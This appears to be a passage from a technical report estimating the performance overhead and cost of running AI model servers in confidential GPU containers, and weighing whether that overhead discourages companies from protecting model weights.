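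NVIDIA's design only supports attaching GPUs when the VM starts, so operators can't prepare for sudden demand by booting spare VMs without GPUs and attaching GPUs when requests arrive. Each spare VM has to hold a GPU while it waits.

NVIDIA's *Configure Image Pull Timeouts* describes three limits that can end a slow start:

| Setting | What it limits | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Kubelet's `runtimeRequestTimeout` | How long the kubelet waits for the container runtime to respond | 2 minutes |
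| Kata runtime's `create_container_timeout` | How long a container can remain in the creation stage | 20 minutes |
| Kata agent's `image_pull_timeout` | How long the guest can spend pulling an image | 20 minutes |

In an earlier guide, NVIDIA asked only for a kubelet limit of more than five minutes. It now recommends raising the limit to 20 minutes to match the two existing Kata limits, so the increase doesn't show that pulls have become slower. NVIDIA's example for a very large image sets the agent's limit to 30 minutes, and the operator must then raise the other two limits as well.

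Each of these limits implies a minimum speed, though none is a measured pull time. A guest needs to average 83 MB/s to download and unpack a 10 GB image in two minutes, or 8.3 MB/s to do it in 20. If the image also contains 140 GB of model weights, the guest needs 125 MB/s to finish in 20 minutes or 83 MB/s to finish in 30. A 10-gigabit network can deliver up to 1,250 MB/s, so the longer limits leave plenty of time for slow registries, unpacking and other pods that share the connection.

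Red Hat's feature request *improve container startup time for very large images (10G+)* reports that downloading such images inside peer-pod VMs sometimes delays startup so much that the deployment fails, but it doesn't say how often. The request suggests building the container image into the VM's disk image. This would remove the separate download but require a new VM image for every update to the model server. Red Hat lists the request as unresolved.

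### Loading 140 GB of weights

After the container starts, the model server must load the model's weights. A 70-billion-parameter model has 140 GB of weights, which fit on a single B200. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured, copying them to the GPU would take about 2.7 seconds in normal mode and 14 or 40 seconds in confidential mode, depending on which of their two conflicting results applies.

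The weights must first reach the VM. The table below estimates the total loading time from a 10-gigabit network and from a fast local drive, assuming each step finishes before the next begins. For the network, it assumes that the owner has encrypted the weights and that one processor core can decrypt 3.4 GB/s, about the encryption speed Yang and colleagues measured. Decryption uses eight cores in the faster case and one in the slower case. Sommer and colleagues measured the drive speeds for unencrypted data in an ordinary VM and for standard LUKS encryption in a confidential VM.

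| Step | Ordinary setup | Confidential, faster case | Confidential, slower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | 112 s | 112 s | 112 s |
| Decrypt | None | 5 s | 41 s |
| Copy to GPU | 3 s | 14 s | 40 s |
| Total from network | 115 s | 131 s | 193 s |
| Read from drive, including any decryption | 10 s | 34 s | 34 s |
| Copy to GPU | 3 s | 14 s | 40 s |
| Total from drive | 13 s | 48 s | 74 s |

Loading from the network takes 14–68% longer in the confidential setup, which adds 16–78 seconds. Loading from the drive takes roughly four to six times as long, which adds 35–61 seconds. These are rough estimates, because the drive speeds come from an AMD machine and the GPU copy speeds from an Intel one.

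A loader can avoid much of this delay by fetching one piece of the weights while it decrypts another and copies a third to the GPU. The total time is then close to that of the slowest step. For weights loaded over the network, the slowest step is the 112-second download in all three columns, so confidentiality adds almost no time. Loading from the drive would take about 10, 34 and 40 seconds.

Loading the weights in pieces also saves memory. NVIDIA's example pod for a large model has 64 GiB of memory, less than half of what the full weights would need. A loader that reuses a small part of that memory avoids most of the 40–60 seconds that a confidential VM could otherwise spend accepting new pages.

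A pod can load weights from a local drive only if they are already there. A fresh confidential VM starts with no data, but Red Hat added support for encrypted persistent storage in version 1.12. The pod attaches a virtual disk, and software inside the guest encrypts it with a key from the attestation service. A restarted pod could then reuse weights it downloaded earlier. This would help less with autoscaling, because a new pod on another server would need its own copy or access to shared storage.

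### No published serving speeds

Neither Red Hat nor NVIDIA appears to have published the throughput of a model server in a confidential Kata pod. The most relevant article, from Red Hat Developer in May 2026, explains how to set up and attest such a pod on OpenShift. Its test program adds 50,000 pairs of numbers to check that the GPU works. That workload is too small to indicate how fast the GPU would run a language model.

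The article also says that hardware encrypts data transfers between the CPU and GPU at the full speed of their PCIe connection. Measured copy speeds are lower, because the CPU does its share of the encryption in software.

Red Hat tested the H100 and the RTX Pro 6000. Its software allows only one confidential GPU per pod, so OpenShift users can't yet split a model across GPUs in a confidential pod. The benchmarks from four- and eight-GPU machines therefore don't apply to these pods.

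Model servers run in these pods. Red Hat completed a project to run vLLM with a confidential GPU on bare metal for a demonstration at NVIDIA's conference, according to its *NVIDIA GTC demo using VLLM server*. The only stated requirement was that the server should run. Red Hat's announcement of version 1.12 features a demonstration in which a model owner sends encrypted weights to hardware that someone else operates, but gives no speeds.

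At the OpenInfra Summit Europe in 2025, NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser emphasized that NVIDIA's software works the same way on bare metal, in ordinary Kata and in confidential containers, according to a write-up by Superuser, an OpenInfra publication. The write-up gives no benchmark results, so it doesn't show whether the software is equally fast in all three.

Kaiser described a Kata feature that could affect performance by reproducing the host's layout of GPUs and network cards inside the VM, so that drivers recognize which devices can exchange data directly. Asad and Grunseid found that GPU confidential mode blocks direct transfers between network cards and GPU memory, so the feature helps a confidential pod less than an ordinary Kata pod with several GPUs. Kaiser expects the TDISP standard for trusted device connections to have less overhead than bounce buffers.

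The Kata project may be the easiest place to collect better data. Its automated tests already deploy one of NVIDIA's packaged model servers in a confidential GPU pod, but they are designed to check that the software works. Recording startup time and tokens per second during these tests would produce regular public measurements. Repeating the measurements in an ordinary container would provide the missing baseline.

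### An estimate against an ordinary container

Until someone runs that comparison, operators have to combine results from different experiments. In processor tests, Chrapek and colleagues separately measured the overhead of virtualization (about 2–5%) and TDX (3–7%). The GPU benchmarks measure the overhead of moving from an ordinary VM to a confidential VM with a protected GPU.

Multiplying all three effects would exaggerate the loss. The GPU benchmarks ran in encrypted VMs, so their results already include the overhead of TDX or SEV-SNP, and multiplying by a separate TDX figure would count that overhead twice. The CPU results come from a job in which the CPU did all the work. In GPU serving, the CPU does much less, and some of its work happens while the GPU is busy.

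A better estimate adds up the delays in each step of generating tokens. Let *T* be the length of a step in an ordinary container and *P* the part of it during which the GPU waits for the CPU. If a VM slows CPU work by a fraction *v*, and confidential mode adds a delay *d*, then:

Throughput loss = (*vP* + *d*) / (*T* + *vP* + *d*)

If a 22-millisecond step includes 2 milliseconds of waiting for the CPU, a VM that slows CPU work by 5% adds 0.1 milliseconds. If confidential mode adds another 0.36 milliseconds, as in one of Asad and Grunseid's tests without overlapping steps, the total loss is about 2%. Applying a 5% slowdown for the VM and another 5% for TDX to the whole step, then multiplying by the GPU delay, would give a loss of nearly 11%.

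The 2-millisecond wait is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for a GPU server in Kata. If the GPU spent the whole step waiting for the CPU, virtualization would slow the step by the full 5%. An allowance of 0–5% for virtualization therefore seems reasonable, provided that the VM's access to the GPU is not itself slow. This allowance estimates the loss for the GPU workload as a whole, so it can be compounded with the loss measured between VMs:

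| Type of server | Measured loss between VMs | Estimated loss against an ordinary container on bare metal |
|---|---|---|
| Patched software, most Blackwell tests | Up to 8% | Up to 13% |
| Patched software, eight GPUs, short answers | About 15% | 15–19% |
| Unpatched SGLang, small model, one B200 | 34–39% | 34–42% |
| Unpatched vLLM, large model, eight B300s | 32–57% | 32–59% |

The server software affects these estimates far more than virtualization does. Operators whose ordinary containers run in rented VMs can use the middle column, because their current servers already include virtualization overhead. The table excludes license fees. NVIDIA's confidential computing features are free for research and trials but require a license in production, according to its *Reference Implementations*.

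Kata itself probably adds little overhead while a server is generating text, since its agent does almost nothing and the network traffic is small, but a poor configuration could push the overhead above the 5% allowance. An ordinary container with no CPU limit can use every core on the host, whereas a Kata pod can use only the virtual processors assigned to its VM. The sample GPU pods in NVIDIA's guides specify memory and GPUs but no CPU limit. If an operator copies that configuration for a model server, the VM may have too few processors to prepare work and encrypt transfers fast enough to keep the GPU busy.

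## Whether the overhead deters protection of model weights

Throughput measurements and rental prices can show that confidential mode costs operators money. Showing that the overhead deters operators from protecting their weights is harder, because they would have to name it as a reason for not doing so, ideally in answer to a question that also listed other reasons. To show that it changed a decision, one would need a documented case of an operator who considered protection, rejected it because of the overhead, and would have accepted it if the overhead had been lower. No operator appears to have published such a case.

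### The cost for 1,000 GPUs

Suppose an operator needs 1,000 fully loaded GPUs to serve a model without protection. The table shows how many more it would need in confidential mode, using the extra-capacity formula L/(1 − L). The yearly cost assumes $6.98 per GPU-hour, the price CloudPrice's *Standard_NC40ads_H100_v5* lists for an ordinary Azure machine with one H100.

| Throughput loss | Where researchers measured a loss of this size | Extra GPUs | Extra cost per year |
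|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Patched SGLang on eight B200s | 31 | $1.9 million |
| 17.5% | One H100 under TDX | 212 | $13 million |
| 39% | Unpatched SGLang with a small model on one B200 | 640 | $39 million |

The original 1,000 GPUs would cost about $61 million a year at the same price. These amounts are rough, because B200s rent for more than H100s and an operator this large would negotiate a discount.

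An operator of this size has little reason to accept the highest loss. Asad and Grunseid report that software patches cut the loss on one GPU from 35–39% to under 1%, though they measured the two figures on different models. At a 1% loss, this fleet would need only about 10 extra GPUs instead of 640. That would save around $38 million a year, which could pay for a lot of engineering. An operator that needs only two GPUs would save about $77,000, which may not justify maintaining a patched server.

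The table also assumes that the fleet has no spare capacity. If demand never exceeds 60% of what the fleet can handle, a 17.5% loss would raise peak use to 73%, and the operator might not need to add capacity. A 39% loss would raise it to 98%, which would cause long queues.

### Price premiums

Some cloud providers charge more for confidential machines. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists surcharges for each virtual processor, each gigabyte of memory and each H100. For a machine with one H100, 26 virtual processors and 234 GB of memory, these surcharges total about $1.10 an hour. A price tracker's page, *Google Compute Engine Machine Type a3-highgpu-1g*, lists that machine's ordinary price in Iowa as $11.06 an hour, so the premium is about 10%.

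The premium is higher for customers who pay less for the machine. It is 17% on the spot market, where Google sells spare machines that it can take back. A three-year commitment lowers the ordinary price to about $4.86 an hour, so the premium would be 23% if Google did not also discount the surcharge.

Wang and colleagues ran their benchmark on this machine type in the same region. Their confidential server needed 17.7–21.1% more capacity, so with the surcharge each token would cost 29–33% more at list prices. For the 1,000-GPU fleet, the surcharge would raise the cost of a 17.5% loss from the equivalent of 212 more ordinary machines to about 330.

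Azure charges no premium for confidential machines in at least one region, East US 2, where CloudPrice's *Standard_NCC40ads_H100_v5* lists both the confidential machine and the ordinary one at $6.98 an hour. Chrapek and colleagues compared these two machine types and measured performance losses of 4.4–7.5%, so protection would raise the cost per token there by about 5–8%. Part of the difference in added cost between the two clouds comes from differences between the benchmarks, but Google's surcharge alone adds more than the whole overhead on Azure.

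### Processors instead of GPUs

A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that serving Llama 2 7B on a confidential H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as on a TDX server. They used Google's spot prices, assumed 128 GB of memory for the TDX server, and varied the number of processor cores.

Larger batches gradually eliminated the CPU's cost advantage over the H100, and longer prompts eliminated it much sooner. With four simultaneous requests, doubling the prompt length took the H100 from 86% more expensive than the CPU to about 10% cheaper.

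CPUs are of little use to owners of large models. Llama 2 70B took more than 200 milliseconds per token on two CPUs, a speed that Chrapek and colleagues consider slower than people read.

### What operators say

The most relevant survey suggests that performance is a secondary concern. Bues (2025), in *Unlocking the Future of Data Security*, reports on 600 IT leaders whom the research firm IDC surveyed in July 2025. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, sponsored the report. IDC asked about the main challenges or risks in adopting confidential computing:

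| Challenge | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Validating attestation | 84.5% |
| Niche technology with a limited track record | 77.7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 74.7% |
| Lock-in from inconsistent cloud offerings | 68.2% |
| Lack of standardization | 62.2% |
| Worse computing performance | 21.3% |

The shares add up to about 452% when five less common answers are included, so respondents chose about 4.5 challenges each on average. Nearly four in five still did not choose performance. But if IDC limited the number of choices, some respondents who worried about speed may have used theirs on other challenges.

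The survey is weaker evidence about model weights because it covered confidential computing in general, and only 18.3% of respondents had it in production. Another 56.7% were still testing it and may not have seen its overhead under full load. Only 6.3%, or about 38 people, had no plans to deploy it. Anyone the overhead had put off completely would most likely be in this group, so its answers would be better evidence of deterrence than the overall totals.

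*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, by Claude developer Anthropic, gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt confidential inference. It describes a different obstacle, incomplete hardware support. Not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, and there was no well-established way to share encrypted host memory with those chips.

Anthropic was therefore exploring a small trusted program that would decrypt the weights and pass them to the chip, with most of the model server outside the trusted boundary. In the meantime, it relied on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the physical machines. The post describes early research from 2025 and doesn't mention speed as a problem, but speed may have mattered more once Anthropic tried to deploy the design.

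Asad and Grunseid make the most direct claim that overhead deters protection. They write that most operators would give up confidentiality if it halved their throughput, but they offer no survey or example, and their employer sells confidential computing. The claim is plausible, though few measured losses are that large. The main exceptions are from Tinfoil's tests of unpatched eight-GPU servers handling only a few requests at once.

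### Negligible overhead or a quarter more capacity

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré argue that the overhead is negligible for models with more than about 10 billion parameters. They measured how many queries per second an H100 could answer with and without protection. Averaged across batch sizes, the overhead was 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.3% for one with 32 billion.

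They also found that the overhead rose significantly at batch sizes of 32 and above, but gave this less weight because they consider such batches untypical of interactive chat. That assumption is questionable for a large operator, since anyone paying for 1,000 GPUs would want large batches to get more tokens from each GPU.

Wang and colleagues suggest adding 15–25% more capacity, which for the fleet above would mean 150–250 GPUs, or $9–15 million a year. Verma and Drean's planning figures, about 14% on Hopper and 25–30% on Blackwell, are for busy servers running unpatched vLLM. NVIDIA measured losses of 1–7.5% on B300s with patched software and calls them minimal.

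The two sides are mostly describing different servers, so both can be right. Whether an operator can ignore the overhead also depends on the value of the weights. If protection costs *K* a year and a theft would cost *V*, protection pays for itself when it lowers the yearly probability of theft by more than *K*/*V*.

If a theft would cost $1 billion, protection at $13 million a year would need to lower the annual probability of theft by 1.3 percentage points to pay for itself, and protection at $1.9 million by only about 0.2. For weights worth $50 million, the thresholds would be 26 points and 3.8 points. A software patch could therefore determine whether protecting the less valuable model is worthwhile, but would be much less likely to change the decision for the more valuable one. These figures exclude the value of keeping customers' prompts private, which would make protection more worthwhile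 in both cases.

Whether the overhead deters a company also depends on its alternative. A company that serves its own model can instead use an ordinary server in a cloud it already trusts. But a company that wants to place its weights in a customer's data center may be unwilling to do so without protection. Its alternative would then be to lose the sale, so it might accept even a large overhead.

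### Limited hardware

Some operators may leave their weights unprotected because they can't rent a suitable machine. CloudPrice lists Azure's confidential H100 machine in 4 regions and the ordinary one in 28. Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*, which announced general availability of its confidential H100s, lists them in 3 zones, compared with 16 regions for the ordinary machine.

Azure's confidential GPU machines have only one GPU each. Microsoft's *NCCads H100 v5 series* lists a single size, with 94 GB of GPU memory. A model with 100 billion parameters at one byte each wouldn't fit, so its owner would need a different machine regardless of the overhead. The confidential machine also lacks accelerated networking and is limited to 30,000 uncached disk operations per second, compared with 100,000 for the ordinary machine.

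Companies that build software for confidential pods have had trouble getting hardware too. Red Hat's *Confidential Containers for AI workloads with GPU accelerators [Tech Preview]*, an undated ticket, makes support for the B200 conditional on the company obtaining one for testing. Some hardware is available, since Verda rents out confidential machines with eight B200s or B300s. Low demand could also partly explain the limited supply, and the overhead could be one cause of that low demand.

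The largest deployments need fast connections between machines, which are hard to get in confidential mode. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB/s for traffic between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB/s without protection. They also cite a study in which encrypting the network added up to 90% overhead. An operator could reasonably call this either a missing feature or poor performance, so a survey that lists them as separate answers may understate how much speed matters.

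### Attestation and debugging

Attestation was the most common concern in IDC's survey, and it creates ongoing work. A software update can change the measurement the hardware reports, so someone has to tell the key service which new values to accept. They also need to know that the measured program matches the source code they reviewed. This requires reproducible builds, in which everyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical program. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds for their confidential AI services.

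Attestation is probably easier for a company protecting its weights than for a user protecting a prompt. The company can build the server software itself and calculate the expected measurement, while a user has to verify software that someone else built. IDC's figure of 84.5% may therefore overstate how much attestation hinders the protection of weights.

Confidential mode also disables many debugging and profiling tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that attackers could use memory dumps or performance counters to get around the protection. No operator appears to have publicly named the loss of these tools as a reason for not using confidential mode, and it was not a listed answer in IDC's survey. But losing them makes slow servers harder to fix, which could keep the overhead higher than necessary.

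### Doubts about the protection

An owner may also decide that the protection is too weak to be worth any overhead. The research organization RAND defines five security levels for model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the top two levels are for models with dangerous capabilities, whose weights the most capable states might try to steal. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for both levels when it is available. (The chief executive of Irregular, the current name of Pattern Labs, co-wrote the RAND report.)

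RAND also requires protection against physical attacks, which current products largely leave out of scope. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites research in which attackers used less than $1,000 of hardware to break NVIDIA's confidential computing, AMD SEV-SNP and Intel SGX (an older technology that protects individual programs). This account is second-hand, and such attacks require physical access to the machine. But a customer who hosts someone else's weights has that access, and NVIDIA lists such hosting as one of the main uses of its reference architecture.

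Another concern is that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, which holds the model's weights while the server runs. Chrapek and colleagues consider this a disadvantage compared with CPUs, which do encrypt their memory. Biderman and colleagues write that the H100 encrypts everything on the GPU, including this memory, but they are probably mistaken, since Verma and Drean also describe the memory as unencrypted.

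The H100 does not encrypt its memory, but the hardware prevents the host from reading it. The memory is also harder to tap than ordinary memory modules because it is in the same package as the GPU. It is less clear whether newer GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that Blackwell would, but they had no access to a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode. Verma and Drean tested B300s, which are Blackwell GPUs, and describe GPU memory as unencrypted without making an exception for the B300.

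Even perfect protection during inference would leave other ways to steal a model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an insecure backup. A company that has not yet secured its backups and staff accounts could reasonably spend its money on those first.

### Companies that already use it

Tinfoil runs every model in confidential mode and accepts the overhead on every token. This shows that a business can operate with the overhead, but it is weak evidence about whether the overhead deters other companies. Tinfoil sells private inference, so it can't turn off the protection to save money, and its customers have already decided that privacy is worth paying for. Companies that found the overhead too high would be unlikely to enter this market, so looking only at vendors of private inference leaves out the operators most likely to be deterred.

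Tinfoil's example is also little evidence about protecting weights, because anyone can download the weights of the models in its benchmarks, such as Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4. The protection benefits Tinfoil's customers mainly by keeping their prompts private.

Cohere is a somewhat better example because it develops its own models, but Cohere's *Security Model* presents its confidential service, Model Vault Encrypted, as a way to protect customers' prompts and responses. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta also run confidential AI services, with user privacy as a central aim. Google's service runs on its own AI chips, so the overheads measured on NVIDIA GPUs don't apply to it.

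### Decisions that performance has changed

Researchers and chip designers have weakened protection to gain speed. Chrapek and colleagues found that most earlier research systems for protecting models put only part of the model in a protected environment, and that the systems' developers cited poor performance as the reason. Slalom, for example, runs the model's linear layers on a GPU and relies on a separate check for some security. Confidential GPUs have since removed much of the need for this compromise.

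NVIDIA left the links between Hopper GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* also describes a compromise in SEV-SNP and SGX, which use deterministic encryption. Writing the same data to the same place twice produces the same encrypted result, and attackers have exploited such patterns. In both cases, concern about overhead led to weaker protection, which may put off owners of model weights who would have accepted a slower but stronger version.

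Cloud providers could give better evidence about operators by publishing how many customers choose confidential GPUs. Figures from Azure's East US 2 region would be especially useful, because a price premium can't explain low uptake there. If the overhead is a major deterrent, uptake should rise as patched model servers become standard, particularly among operators of small models, who would benefit most from the patches. Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to have released such figures.
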